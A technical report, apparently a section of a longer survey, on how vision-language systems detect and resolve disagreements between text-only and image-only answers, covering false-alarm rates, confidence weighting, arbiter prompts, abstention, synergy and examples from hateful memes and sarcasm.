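A false-alarm rate of 10.5% measured on 400 matched pairs has a margin of error of 3 percentage points. If 2% of pairs contain a conflict and the method detects 81.6% of those, the share of warnings that are correct could be anywhere from about 11% to 18%. The approximation used for this margin fails when the sample contains no false alarms. The upper limit of the rate is then about 3/n, where n is the number of matched pairs, so 300 pairs without a false alarm show only that the rate is probably below 1%.

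The share of conflicts in the sample doesn't have to match real use. *Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation* uses test sets in which 25%, 50% and 75% of the pairs are mismatched. Changing this share affects overall accuracy and the proportion of warnings that are right, but not the detection and false-alarm rates, as long as the pairs are otherwise of the same kind. Developers can therefore measure these two rates on a balanced sample, then put the real share of conflicts into the formula.

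Estimating the share of real files that contain conflicts requires a second sample, drawn at random from those files and checked by people. If 10 of 500 files contain conflicts, the estimate is 2%, but the true share could plausibly be from 1.1% to 3.6%. Over that range, with the rates predicted for GPT-4o, between 8% and 23% of the warnings would be correct.

Once the system is running, the share of pairs that receive a warning, f, provides a rough check:

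π = (f − a) / (d − a).

If 12% of pairs receive a warning, the predicted rates for GPT-4o give an estimate of 2.1% for π, the share of pairs that conflict. But if the true false-alarm rate is 9% instead of 10.5%, π is 4.1%. When conflicts are rare, most warnings are false alarms, so a small error in the false-alarm rate has a large effect on the estimate.

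## Rules for choosing an answer when the two disagree

When the text-only and image-only answers differ, a system can output a mismatch label and stop, as in *Mixed Signals*, or it can apply a rule to decide what happens next. There are four main rules:

| Rule | Assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Always prefer one input | That input is right in most disagreements | Its errors go through without a warning |
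| Weight the answers by confidence | Confidence is lower when an answer is likely to be wrong | A confident misreading beats a cautious correct answer |
| Let another model call arbitrate | The arbiter can tell which input deserves more trust | The arbiter follows a plausible but false text |
| Withhold an answer and refer the case to a person | Someone has the time and information to settle it | False alarms fill the queue |

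A system that picks an answer should output the mismatch label alongside it, so that the user still learns about the conflict.

### Always preferring one input

A hospital might decide to always trust the X-ray over the report. Separate querying makes this rule easy to apply, because the system just returns the image-only answer. The rule is harder to apply with joint prompting, because models often don't follow the instruction. Pan and colleagues gave four models conflicting pairs from MC² and told them to answer from the image. The models' answers agreed with the image only 38.8% to 61.1% of the time, although every model's did so more than 82% of the time when it had the image alone. When told to follow the text instead, LLaVA-OneVision-7B did so on only 14.4% of the questions in the benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues.

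*MM-SystemOneBias* (2026) reports a similar problem in eight models that make judgments such as whether a product is faulty or a robot has completed its task. The models rejected 86.5% of false claims about images when asked about them alone. When conflicting text accompanied a task, however, they got 26.4% of the tasks wrong, and telling them to put the image first only reduced this to 20.0%. Even with this instruction, 14.7% of answers were wrong in cases where the model had rejected the claim when asked about it alone.

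A rule that always follows one input works only if that input is right when the two disagree, which is harder than being right most of the time. In an invented example, a hospital's reports support the true diagnosis in 98% of files and its X-rays in 95%, errors in the two are independent, and the model reads both perfectly. On a yes-or-no question, the inputs disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. In 10,000 files, only the X-ray is wrong in 490 and only the report is wrong in 190. A system that always followed the report would be wrong in 28% of the disagreements, even though only 2% of the reports are wrong.

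Many disagreements are false alarms. In those cases, the better choice is the answer from whichever input the model reads more accurately. In *Mixed Signals*, GPT-4o answered correctly 98.8% of the time from the original description of a photograph and 67.7% from the photograph itself. If those errors were independent, the description-only answer would be right in about 98% of the false alarms and the image-only answer in about 2%. A designer who prefers the image-only answer because photographs seem more trustworthy than captions could therefore lose accuracy.

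Pan and colleagues also tried applying a preference only when the inputs appear to conflict. They compare the model's scores for possible next tokens when it has only the image with its scores when it has only the text, using the 50 highest-scoring tokens from each. The comparison gives a cosine similarity s, which is lower when the scores differ more. They then shift the model's attention towards the preferred input with strength

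α = α_max / (1 + exp(−(τ − s) / λ)),

where τ is a threshold chosen on 200 examples and λ controls how gradually the strength changes. The shift is close to its maximum when s is far below τ and close to zero when s is far above it.

On mixtures of matched and conflicting pairs, this let Qwen3-VL-8B keep most of the benefit of seeing matching inputs together while following the preferred input more often when the two conflicted. Pan and colleagues acknowledge, though, that when the preferred input is fixed in advance, answering from that input alone may be a strong alternative.

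### Weighting by confidence

Instead of fixing a preference, a system can give more weight to the answer with more confidence behind it. Let p_T be the probability of "yes" according to the text-only call and p_V the probability according to the image-only call. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand and the errors are independent, the combined odds of "yes" are

[p_T / (1 − p_T)] × [p_V / (1 − p_V)].

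Suppose the text-only answer is "yes" with probability 0.9 and the image-only answer is "no" with probability 0.8. The odds of "yes" are 9 to 1 from the text and 1 to 4 from the image. Multiplying them gives combined odds of 9 to 4, which is a probability of 9/13, or about 0.69.

That figure doesn't show that the two calls disagree. If both weakly favour "yes", each at 0.6, the odds are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, which is also a probability of 0.69. A doctor who saw only the combined figure couldn't tell whether the report and the X-ray both weakly suggested pneumonia or strongly contradicted each other.

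The system could also report how likely the inputs are to differ. When the two answers disagree, the inputs differ if both readings are right or both are wrong. If the model has a 0.9 chance of having read one input correctly and a 0.8 chance for the other, the probability that the inputs differ is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, before allowing for how rare conflicts are. For the two weak answers of "yes", it is 0.48.

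Multiplying the odds conflates a model's confidence in its reading of an input with confidence that the answer is true. If a model is 99% sure that an X-ray shows clear lungs, this rule counts the 99% as evidence about the patient, even though the model may have no way of knowing that the X-ray belongs to someone else.

The formula also counts any prior belief twice, because both answers already include it. Dividing by the prior odds corrects this. If the model's prior is 4 to 1 against pneumonia, the image-only answer of "no" at 0.8 matches the prior and adds no evidence, so the corrected odds in the example are (9 × 1/4) ÷ 1/4, or 9 to 1 for pneumonia.

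Overconfidence can reverse the result. If text-only answers given with 0.9 confidence are right only 70% of the time, the text's odds for "yes" should be 7 to 3. Combining these with the image's odds of 4 to 1 for "no" gives "no" a probability of 0.63.

#### Confidence when an input is hard to read

A rule based on confidence depends on the model being less confident when its answer is likely to be wrong. Ferdous (2026) tested this in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, using 100 photographs of food, each with four possible labels. Severely darkening the photographs lowered the accuracy of Qwen2-VL-2B from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, but its average stated confidence was still 0.87.

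In most conditions, the probabilities the model assigned to its answer tokens were more informative than the confidence it stated. Ferdous measured how often a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. On clean photographs, the token probabilities scored 0.92 and the stated confidence 0.49. In severe darkness, however, the token probabilities scored only 0.62, with an interval that included 0.5. Ferdous therefore recommends checking image quality before the model answers, instead of relying on a confidence threshold afterwards.

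This was a small test by an independent researcher, using two models of about 2 billion parameters and one kind of question. The other model, SmolVLM, gave a usable confidence score in only one of five pilot attempts. But *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026), summarizing earlier research, also describes stated confidence as generally too high, with most scores between 80 and 100. One of the studies it covers did find that stated confidence could be better calibrated than estimates from repeated sampling in some language models.

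Asking for separate confidence scores for seeing and reasoning may not help much. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of the written analysis that came before such scores. The distribution of visual confidence barely changed in about 64% to 73% of cases for Qwen3-VL-8B, and in 70% to 79% for a version trained to be better calibrated. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily reflect the blur or darkness the model has just described.

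#### Confidence and competence

The clearest comparison of weighting rules comes from simple classifiers, not vision-language models. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) combined two input channels in each of three systems. One system used the text of Reddit posts with tabular data about authors and communities, another news messages with behavioural data, and the third speech with audio and visual features. They damaged one channel by rescaling and shifting its data and adding noise.

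They compared plain averaging, confidence weighting and "competence" weighting. Competence weighting multiplies a channel's confidence by

exp(−β × excess drift),

where excess drift is how far the incoming data have moved from the data on which the system was certified, beyond a baseline, and β sets the size of the penalty. Calculating it doesn't require correct answers. If this factor halved the weight of the text in the pneumonia example, the weights would be 0.45 for the text and 0.8 for the image. The weighted average for "yes" would be (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 1.25, or about 0.45, so the system would answer "no".

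When the text channel failed on the Reddit data, the error rate was 45% with confidence weighting and 31% with competence weighting. When the language channel failed on the speech data, the rates were 51.1% and 43.1%, so even competence weighting was not much better than guessing.

Shakhovska and colleagues emphasise that confidence weighting matched plain averaging to three decimal places. The two must match when there are two channels and a yes-or-no label, because under their formulas both methods choose the more confident channel's answer, as does multiplying the odds. The match is therefore no extra evidence against confidence weighting, but the error rates do show how badly it can work when a damaged channel stays confident.

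No comparable test exists for separate text-only and image-only calls. A drift check might catch photographs that are darker than usual, but it would probably miss a well-written report filed under the wrong patient, because the report itself looks normal.

#### Treating each input as an agent

In *When One Modality Sabotages the Others*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2025) combined four calls, rather than two, to identify a speaker's emotion in a video. One "agent" received a transcript, another a description of the voice, a third a description of the face and posture, and a fourth all three. Each agent returned possible emotions with confidence scores from 1 to 100. The system added the scores for each emotion and chose the emotion with the highest total.

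Under this rule, one confident error can outweigh two correct answers. Leaving out the joint view, suppose the text agent gives "sad" a score of 50, the vision agent gives "sad" 40 and the audio agent gives "angry" 95. "Angry" wins by 95 to 90. The researchers use the term "modality sabotage" for a confident error from one input that makes the combined result wrong. To find potential cases, they counted wrong answers in which an agent had put at least 70% of its total score on one emotion. Audio was the main source of these errors, and text contributed most often to correct results.

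The table compares the combined result with the joint agent alone. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset and model | Joint agent correct | Combined answer correct | Correct emotion in combined top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| MER, GPT-5-nano | 38 | 33 | 97 |
| MER, GPT-4o-mini | 35 | 23 | 85 |
| MELD, GPT-5-nano | 27 | 36 | 92 |
| MELD, GPT-4o-mini | 30 | 45 | 90 |
| IEMOCAP, GPT-5-nano | 28 | 29 | 76 |
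| IEMOCAP, GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 24 | 72 |

Combining the agents clearly improved results on MELD but worsened them in three of the other four cases. The top-five figures suggest that the right emotion often remained among the alternatives, though high figures are easier to reach because the datasets have few emotions.

Each agent also rated the quality of its own data, for example whether the transcript was noisy or the face was partly hidden. Weighting the scores by these ratings usually made little difference and sometimes lowered accuracy, by 8 percentage points for GPT-5-nano on MELD. This agrees with other evidence that a model's own assessment is a poor guide to how far to trust an input. The individual answers still help identify which input caused an error. A text-and-image system could keep similar records by adding a call that uses both inputs to its two separate calls.

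### Letting another model call arbitrate

An arbiter can consider details that a single confidence score leaves out, such as a report that part of the image is hidden. Lai and Huang ran the main test of this approach on 499 AI-generated images from the WHOOPS! collection, which show scenes that defy common sense. For each image, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question, the answer shown in the image, and a false sentence that supported the commonsense answer instead.

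The arbiter, which weighs the image-only witness's report against the text, also receives the witness's confidence score. Its prompt gives this guidance:

- If the witness's confidence is above 0.7 and its report contradicts the text, trust the witness.
- If the confidence is below 0.4, or the witness reports that it can't see the relevant evidence, the arbiter may rely on the text or general knowledge.
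- Otherwise, weigh the evidence, with a preference for what the image shows.

The prompt states these thresholds, but no code enforces them. They may also have had little effect. Lai and Huang used saved answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate a simpler rule that kept the arbiter's answer only above a chosen confidence level. Any level from 0 to 0.85 gave almost the same accuracy, because the witness's scores were mostly high.

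They tested six models on the full procedure and three alternatives. In "witness alone", the witness's report is the final answer. In "witness shown the text", the witness also receives the false text, and an arbiter still gives the final answer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Joint prompt | Witness alone | Witness shown the text | Full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9 | 49.7 | 63.7 | 84.2 |
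| Gemini 2.5 | 66.7 | 54.9 | 81.8 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 41.7 | 35.9 | 75.6 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3 | 39.7 | 71.7 | 79.9 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.3 | 32.5 | 64.0 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 77.8 | 48.3 | 64.5 | 68.0 |

GPT-5.1 improved the most. Although its joint prompt included an instruction to prioritise the image, 92.0% of its answers matched the false claim in the text. The full procedure reduced this to 8.4%.

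#### What produced the gains

Withholding the text from the witness accounts for only part of the improvement. GPT-5.1 scored 55.8 points above its joint score when the witness was given the text, and withholding the text added another 20.5 points. For Gemini 2.5, Qwen3-Thinking, Claude and Qwen3-Instruct, withholding the text added between 3.5 and 8.2 points. For Kimi-K2.5, it lowered accuracy by 5.2 points.

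Using the witness's report alone as the answer was also less accurate than the joint prompt for every model except GPT-5.1. Adding the arbiter raised accuracy by 19.7 to 44.1 points, and more answers improved than got worse for every model. With GPT-5.1, 185 answers improved and 13 got worse.

An arbiter could improve on the witness, even after reading a false text, partly because it turns a long description into a direct answer. Lai and Huang's experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of weighing the evidence better.

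The wording of the prompts is another possible cause. Many of the questions, like the one about the soup utensil, ask about the typical case, but the arbiter's prompt instructs the model to answer for the particular image. The joint prompt lacks this instruction, and a single joint prompt that included it raised GPT-5.1's accuracy to 50.5%.

Results with accurate text also suggest that much of the full procedure's benefit comes from clarifying the task or organising the evidence rather than from resolving a contradiction. When the text correctly described the strange scene and so did not conflict with the image, GPT-5.1 scored 17.8% with the joint prompt and 79.4% with the full procedure. Gemini 2.5 gained more from the full procedure with accurate text (38.1 points) than with false text (19.7 points). This comparison depends on Gemini's accurate texts and image-based answers being correct,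 which no one has checked separately.

#### When joint prompting does better

Qwen3-Instruct was more accurate with the joint prompt (77.8%) than with the full procedure (68.0%). Lai and Huang suggest that some models use even a false text as a "scaffold" to work out what kind of object the question is about. In one case, Qwen3-Instruct correctly answered "rabbit-shaped" when given both inputs, but the full procedure returned "rectangular or square".

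The results also depended on who wrote the text. Lai and Huang had GPT-4o write new false texts for 100 of the unusual images and tested four models on them. The figures are again percentages.

| Model | Joint prompt | Witness alone | Full procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68.0 | 61.0 | 85.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 89.0 | 60.0 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 84.0 | 54.0 | 68.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 88.0 | 59.0 | 72.0 |

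Joint prompting was better for three of the four models, by only four images for Gemini and by 16 for each of the other two. The procedure still helped GPT-5.1, although the drop to 7.9% evidently depended on how Gemini had worded the false texts. Developers would have to test the arbiter on text from the same source as their own system's text.

#### What the test leaves out

The image is right by construction in all of these conflicts, so a prompt that favours the image has an advantage. The test can't show whether the arbiter would correctly choose the text if the image were wrong, for example if a hospital file contained another patient's X-ray. Lai and Huang say their results don't justify always trusting images.

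A fairer test of arbitration would include both errors in the text and errors in the image. *When Image and Text Disagree* (Catapang, 2026) provides questions in four versions: both inputs are right, only the image is right, only the text is right, or neither is right. Four open models were 17 to 46 percentage points less accurate when the evidence conflicted than when it matched. The models often favoured one input instead of working out which was reliable, and those that favoured text had particular trouble when only the image was right. Testing a separate arbiter on the benchmark's 3,768 examples could show whether it does better.

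Lai and Huang's scoring also gives an arbiter no extra credit for mentioning the contradiction. *Tri-PvP* (2026), a benchmark with images, audio and text, scores this separately. A response gets credit for reporting a conflict if it acknowledges that the sources disagree and doesn't confidently dismiss one of them, whether or not it gives a final answer. A response that only states that the image shows a piano and the text mentions a clarinet gets no credit. A developer who wants both an answer and a warning could likewise score the two separately.

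The arbiter also receives the external text itself but not the image, so a persuasive false text can still influence it. Kimi-K2.5 adopted the false text in 23.0% of answers with the joint prompt and 29.1% with the full procedure.

*DepressionAgent* (2026), a system for assessing depression risk, treats its inputs more evenly. One branch assesses the person's words and another assesses audio and video. A judgment agent then labels the two assessments "consistent" or "conflict". If they conflict, the system looks for a cause, such as overlooked evidence, and sends its findings back for the branches to reconsider. This might correct a misreading. But if the findings reveal what the other branch concluded, the branches' second answers are no longer independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that the first disagreement was a mistake.

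The order of the evidence may matter in any arbiter prompt. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) found that models can reach different judgments when the order of the same image and text changes. It keeps the instructions before both inputs, because moving them along with the text would make it unclear which change caused the difference. Developers could test an arbiter the same way by swapping the report and the text and changing nothing else.

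### Withholding an answer

Referring a case to a person makes sense when a wrong answer would cost much more than a check. If q is the probability that the system's best answer is right, C_w the cost of a wrong answer and C_r the cost of a referral, then answering is cheaper only if

q > 1 − C_r / C_w.

In the pneumonia example, q is 0.69. If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as a referral, the system should answer only when q is above 0.95, so it should refer this case to a person. If a wrong answer is three times as bad, the threshold is 0.67 and the system should answer. The calculation assumes that the person always gets the case right and that q is accurate, which the evidence on confidence gives reason to doubt. Referring every disagreement is simpler and avoids estimating q, but when conflicts are rare, most referrals will be false alarms.

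A system can use other measures to decide when to withhold an answer. Shakhovska and colleagues used signs of drift and uncertainty to rank inputs to a text classifier by risk. When the classifier answered only the safest 70%, its error rate fell from 29% to 23% on Telegram messages and from 32% to 27% on Reddit posts. They also recommend withholding an answer when the only reliable channel fails, because no weighting rule can then recover the right answer from the other channel.

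In a reanalysis of 17 war-damaged bridges near Kyiv, a simple threshold on changes in satellite radar data classified ten as damaged. Two of those classifications relied on poor data from before the attacks, so a stricter rule referred those two bridges for inspection and accepted the other eight classifications. Because the stricter rule depends on the quality of the evidence, it can catch cases in which no second input disagrees.

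A model can also learn when to withhold an answer. *CARGO-VL* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on groups of four versions of the same question, following Catapang's design. The model should answer if at least one input is right and abstain only if both are wrong, so a conflict alone is not a reason to abstain. To discourage the model from refusing everything, the training sets separate limits on two error rates: 35% for answering when both inputs are wrong, and 10% for abstaining when there is a supported answer.

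Choosing an answer is harder than withholding one after a mismatch, because the model has to work out which input is right. Jiang and colleagues' model was correct on 48.1% of the held-out questions where only the image was right, compared with 43.8% for a model with ordinary fine-tuning. Their model scored 98.2% where both inputs were wrong, but this is not the rate of abstention, because the benchmark also accepts an answer that matches neither input. More than half of the training groups came from other parts of the same benchmark, which may have made the test easier.

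When the image and text support the same wrong answer, separate querying would find no disagreement and would pass on the error, even if the model read both inputs perfectly. Referring every mismatch to a person would not catch these errors either.

Catapang also argues for counting abstentions separately from invented answers. Qwen3-VL-4B abstained on 31.7% of conflicts, whereas Gemma-3n-E2B gave unsupported answers on 51.9%. A single "hallucination" score would combine these two outcomes, even though only an abstention can alert someone to check the file.

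The person who receives a referred case needs to see the conflicting evidence as well as the word "Mismatch". For the X-ray file, the system could show both answers, the sentence in the report that mentions pneumonia, and the original image. The doctor could then check the names and dates as well as the diagnosis.

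## Questions that need both inputs, and mismatches that are not errors

A staircase lamp often has a switch at each end of the stairs, wired so that the lamp is on only when the switches are in different positions. Suppose a text gives the position of the top switch, a photograph shows the bottom one, and the question is whether the lamp is on.

| Top switch (text) | Bottom switch (photograph) | Lamp |
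|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Off |
| Up | Down | On |
| Down | Up | On |
| Down | Down | Off |

If all four rows are equally likely, knowing one switch leaves the chance that the lamp is on at 50%, while knowing both tells you whether it is on. This relation is called an exclusive or. Separate querying fails on it however well the model reads, because even a perfect reader of one input can only guess. If both calls guess at random, the system outputs "Mismatch" half the time, the right answer a quarter of the time and the wrong answer a quarter of the time. If both calls return "cannot tell" instead, the system raises no false alarms but doesn't answer the question.

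Ordinary captions can cause the same problem. A photograph shows two runners, one in red on the left and one in blue on the right. The caption reads "Ana (left) beat Maria by a second", and the question is what colour the winner wore. The caption doesn't mention a colour, and the photograph doesn't show who won. If the image-only call picks blue and the text-only call returns "cannot tell", a system that treats the text as irrelevant will output "blue", even though Ana wore red.

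### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Liang, Ling and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Learning Without Labeled Multimodal Data*, use a method called partial information decomposition to divide what two inputs reveal about an answer. Redundant information (R) is available from either input. Unique information is available from only one of them (U_T for the text, U_V for the image). Synergistic information (S) exists only when both inputs are considered together. The parts add up to the total:

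I(T, V; Y) = R + U_T + U_V + S

Here T is the text, V is the image, Y is the correct answer, and I is the amount of information in bits. One bit is enough to decide between two equally likely answers. The text alone provides R + U_T and the image alone provides R + U_V, so neither provides S.

In the lamp example, S is one bit and the other parts are zero. For the runners, suppose the winner's shirt is equally likely to be any of eight colours, so identifying the colour takes three bits. The photograph narrows the choice to two colours, so it provides two bits of unique information. The caption alone provides none, but combined with the photograph it provides the last bit, which is synergy.

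Liang and colleagues define synergy by comparing the real dataset with every hypothetical dataset in which the text and the image each relate to the answer as they do in the real one. Synergy is how much more the two inputs together reveal about the answer in the real dataset than in the hypothetical one where they reveal least. So testing a model on one input at a time can't measure synergy. If the lamp depended on a third switch that neither input showed, each call would still be right half the time, but having both inputs would no longer help.

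The table applies this division to the rules for combining separate answers.

| Combination rule | Redundant | Unique | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on agreement, otherwise output "Mismatch" | Kept | Kept if the other call returns "cannot tell" | Lost |
| Always prefer one input | Kept | Kept for that input only | Lost |
| Weight the answers by confidence | Kept | Kept if the uninformed call has low confidence | Lost |
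| Give an arbiter the text and a witness report | Kept | Kept for the text, and for the image if the report includes it | Kept if the report includes the necessary detail |

Joint prompting gives the model all of this information, though a model with a strong modality bias may not use it.

### What disagreement shows

Separate querying treats disagreement as a sign of contradiction, but Liang and colleagues prove a weaker connection. Let α be the average difference, over a dataset, between the predictions of a text-only classifier and an image-only classifier. If each makes the best possible use of its input, then

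S ≥ cα − max(U_T, U_V),

where c is a constant that depends on the number of possible labels and on how one measures the difference.

The proof compares each single-input classifier with the best classifier that has both inputs. The text-only classifier can differ from this joint classifier only to the extent that the image adds information, which is the image's unique information plus the synergy, U_V + S. Likewise, the image-only classifier can differ from it only to the extent that the text adds information, U_T + S. When the two single-input classifiers disagree, at least one of them must differ from the joint classifier. Substantial disagreement therefore requires unique information or synergy, and if there is little unique information, there must be synergy.

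The result depends on both classifiers being optimal, because a classifier that reads its input badly adds disagreement that comes from its own errors rather than from the inputs. In *Mixed Signals*, for example, GPT-4o mini misjudged most of the spatial statements when it worked from the photographs, so its two answers must often have differed on matched pairs, even though either input was enough to answer the question.

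Even optimal classifiers can disagree when neither input contains an error. Suppose an X-ray shows a kind of shadow that is usually harmless, while the report gives a biopsy result showing cancer. The best image-only answer is "harmless" and the best text-only answer is "cancer". The report contains information that the X-ray lacks, so a doctor who saw the pair labeled a mismatch would look for a mistake that isn't there.

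Liang and colleagues found this pattern in MIMIC, a hospital dataset that combines a table of patient data with sensor readings. Disagreement between the classifiers was fairly high, at 0.13, but synergy was close to zero. They attribute the disagreement to unique information in the table.

The theorem also concerns averages over a dataset, so it can't identify the cause of disagreement in a particular file. Low disagreement doesn't rule out synergy, either. If the answer is the exclusive or of the two inputs, there is full synergy and no disagreement, because the optimal classifier for each input alone gives both answers a probability of 50%. In a dataset of humour in TED talks, disagreement was only 0.03, but the estimated synergy was 0.18.

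### Harmless inputs with a hateful combination

The separate answers for the text and the image can agree and still be wrong, and memes are the best-known examples. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) pairs the sentence "love the way you smell today" with a picture of a skunk. Each is harmless alone, but together they are an insult. If the question is whether the meme is offensive, both calls should return "no", and the system reports that answer without a warning.

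The Facebook AI researchers built a dataset of 10,000 memes to test whether models could combine the two inputs. For each hateful meme, they looked for "benign confounders", minimal changes to the image or the text that make the meme harmless. In the skunk example, the skunk could be replaced with roses, or the text could be changed to "skunks have a very particular smell". If they found one harmless version by changing only the image and another by changing only the text, they counted the original as multimodal hate.

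Half of the memes in the test set are hateful. Multimodal hate makes up 40% of the set, and memes that are hateful because of one input alone make up another 10%. A system that judged each input perfectly but separately would miss four-fifths of the hateful memes, or 40% of the set, so its accuracy would be 60%.

The models in the study performed roughly in line with that figure:

| Method | Test accuracy (%) |
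|---|---|
| Image alone (better of two models) | 52.7 |
| Text alone | 62.8 |
| Average of separate image and text scores | 63.2 |
| Best joint model | 69.5 |
| People | 84.7 |

Averaging the separate scores added only 0.4 points to the text-only result, less than the variation between training runs. The text-only model probably exceeded 60% by learning which words and topics tended to appear in hateful memes.

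Joint models have since improved. In the competition that followed, the top three entries on the public leaderboard reached 83.4% to 85.8%, according to VentureBeat's *AI still struggles to recognize hateful memes, but it's slowly improving*. But good results on this dataset don't necessarily carry over to other memes. In *FBHM*, Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) made 5,000 new memes from 500 templates, with ten versions of each template that differed only in the group they were about. GPT-5-mini was right on 74.2% of the Hateful Memes test set but on only 58.4% of the new test set, where labelling every meme hateful would score 66.7%.

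The researchers conclude that models rely on patterns specific to the older datasets. They improved Qwen3-VL-8B by learning small adjustments to its internal states from 500 of their memes. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless memes, rose from 46.0 to 72.8. Those 500 memes used the same 25 rhetorical types as the test set, so the gain might be smaller on unfamiliar types. The benchmark also includes memes whose text is hateful by itself, so its scores don't measure only the ability to combine text and images.

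Models also made the opposite error of labeling ironic praise and replies to hate speech as hateful. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this to hate-associated words appearing near a group's name. These words look suspicious in isolation even though the whole message is harmless.

*Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026) uses five labels for the safety of an image, a text request and the combination:

| Image | Text | Combination | Result of separate safety judgments |
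|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Safe | Correct agreement |
| Safe | Safe | Unsafe | Misleading agreement |
| Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Disagreement |
| Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe | Disagreement |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Correct agreement |

This report added the last column, which assumes that both calls judge their input correctly. In the two rows where the judgments differ, the inputs don't contradict each other, and the right rule is to reject the request if either input is unsafe. The scheme has no label for a combination that is safe even though one part looks unsafe, such as a reply that quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. The rejection rule would block that reply.

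Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025), in *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, argue that GPT-4o mini makes this mistake because separate filters screen the image and the text before the model processes them together. Their evidence is weak. They took 144 memes that the model had refused to analyse and submitted the images alone. The model refused to analyse half of the images, and the researchers attributed the other 72 refusals to the text. They didn't submit the text alone, so the combination of image and text may have caused some of those refusals.

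### Sarcasm, figures of speech and differences in time

Text and images can also conflict on purpose, as in sarcasm. Suppose someone posts a photograph of a flooded campsite with the words "Perfect weather for our holiday". If the question is whether the weather was good, the text-only answer is "yes" and the image-only answer is "no". The literal contents conflict only because the writer is being sarcastic. If the question is whether the writer is pleased, the photograph may not provide an answer, and the system might then return "yes" from the text. Separate querying would then miss the sarcasm and report no mismatch.

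Sarcasm detectors use such conflicts as evidence. *Evaluating Open-Source Vision-Language Models for Multimodal Sarcasm Detection* (2025) describes incongruity between text and image as characteristic of sarcasm. In *GDCNet* (Zhang, Lian and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a factual caption for the image. The system then measures how far this caption differs from the original text in meaning and sentiment, and how well the text fits the image. Comparing the caption with the text resembles comparing answers from separate queries, but the system treats a difference as a clue to the writer's intention. The researchers report the best result to date on MMSD2.0, a standard sarcasm benchmark.

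In the lamp example, suppose each call guesses "on" when its own switch is up and "off" when it is down. The guesses then differ exactly when the lamp is on. A rule that outputs "on" when they differ and "off" when they agree would therefore always be right, although each guess is right only half the time. A detector that treats every mismatch as an error would report one every time the lamp was on.

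Recognising that a conflict is sarcastic is harder than finding the conflict. According to *Dynamic Gated Cross-Modal Fusion with Sarcastic-aware Contrastive Regularization for Multimodal Sarcasm Detection* (2026), the labels in the MMSD2.0 dataset record whether each pair is sarcastic. They don't mark pairs in which someone attached the wrong picture, so a high score on the dataset wouldn't show that a detector can tell such a mistake from sarcasm.

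Liang and colleagues measured the benefit of combining inputs for sarcasm detection on MUStARD, a set of 690 video clips from television comedies. The best single-input model was 74% accurate, and combining separate models by adding their scores or voting did no better. Models trained to capture interactions between the inputs reached 79%. On MIMIC, where most of the useful information was in the table, all three approaches reached 92%. The sarcasm models were trained classifiers for speech and video, not prompted vision-language models, but the pattern fits the idea that sarcasm depends partly on synergy.

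However, many sarcastic remarks are recognisable from the words alone. In *Multimodal Fusion Interactions*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate, from 0 to 5, the contributions of text and video in a sample of MUStARD clips. On average, they rated the text's unique contribution 2.7, synergy 2.1 and the video's unique contribution 0.6. The raters barely agreed with one another about synergy, so the averages are only a rough guide.

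Figurative language causes similar false alarms. One of the datasets that Liang, Ling and colleagues used pairs images with captions such as "the car is as fast as a cheetah". When asked which animal the scene contains, a text-only call might mistakenly return "cheetah" while the image-only call returns "none". A magazine might also illustrate an article about rising rents with a drawing of a house floating away on balloons. Comparing the drawing with the article makes no sense, because the drawing isn't evidence about any real house.

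A before or after picture may not match the text because the two describe different times. For example, a report might describe a renovated kitchen but include only a photograph of the old one. When asked the colour of the cupboards, the model could correctly answer "white" from the text and "brown" from the photograph. Asking for the colour after the renovation helps only if the model can identify from the image alone which stage the photograph shows. If it can't, it should answer "cannot tell".

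An out-of-context photograph can agree with the text even when the post is misleading. For example, a news post about a flood this week might use a genuine photograph of a flood ten years ago. If the model is asked whether the street is flooded, it will answer "yes" for both the text and the photograph. The mistake is in the date, which the photograph may not show, so neither a joint prompt nor separate querying can reliably find it without outside information. Web searches, which *MERIT* uses, might reveal where the photograph first appeared.

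### Passing on details instead of answers

One possible fix is to have each separate call report the relevant details, as the *Mixed Signals* prompts do when an input is insufficient, and have a later call work out the answer from those reports. For the lamp, the reports "top switch up" and "bottom switch down" recover all the synergy. For the skunk meme, the sentence and the word "skunk" are probably enough.

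The runner example is harder because the image-only call has no access to the caption, so its report may omit the details that matter for the comparison. A report of "two runners near a finish line" leaves out the shirts, and one of "a red shirt and a blue shirt" leaves out who is wearing which. A longer report is more likely to contain the necessary detail, but it includes more irrelevant differences that a combining call might mistake for contradictions.

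*When Helpers Become Hazards* (2026) replaced images with captions in 400 examples from a benchmark of safety in daily life. Earlier studies had found that models behaved more safely with captions than with images. In this test, captions didn't improve the results of InternVL2.5-8B-MPO or Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and improved those of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B by only about 4.75%. The paper attributes this to captions often leaving out the small visual details that made situations unsafe.

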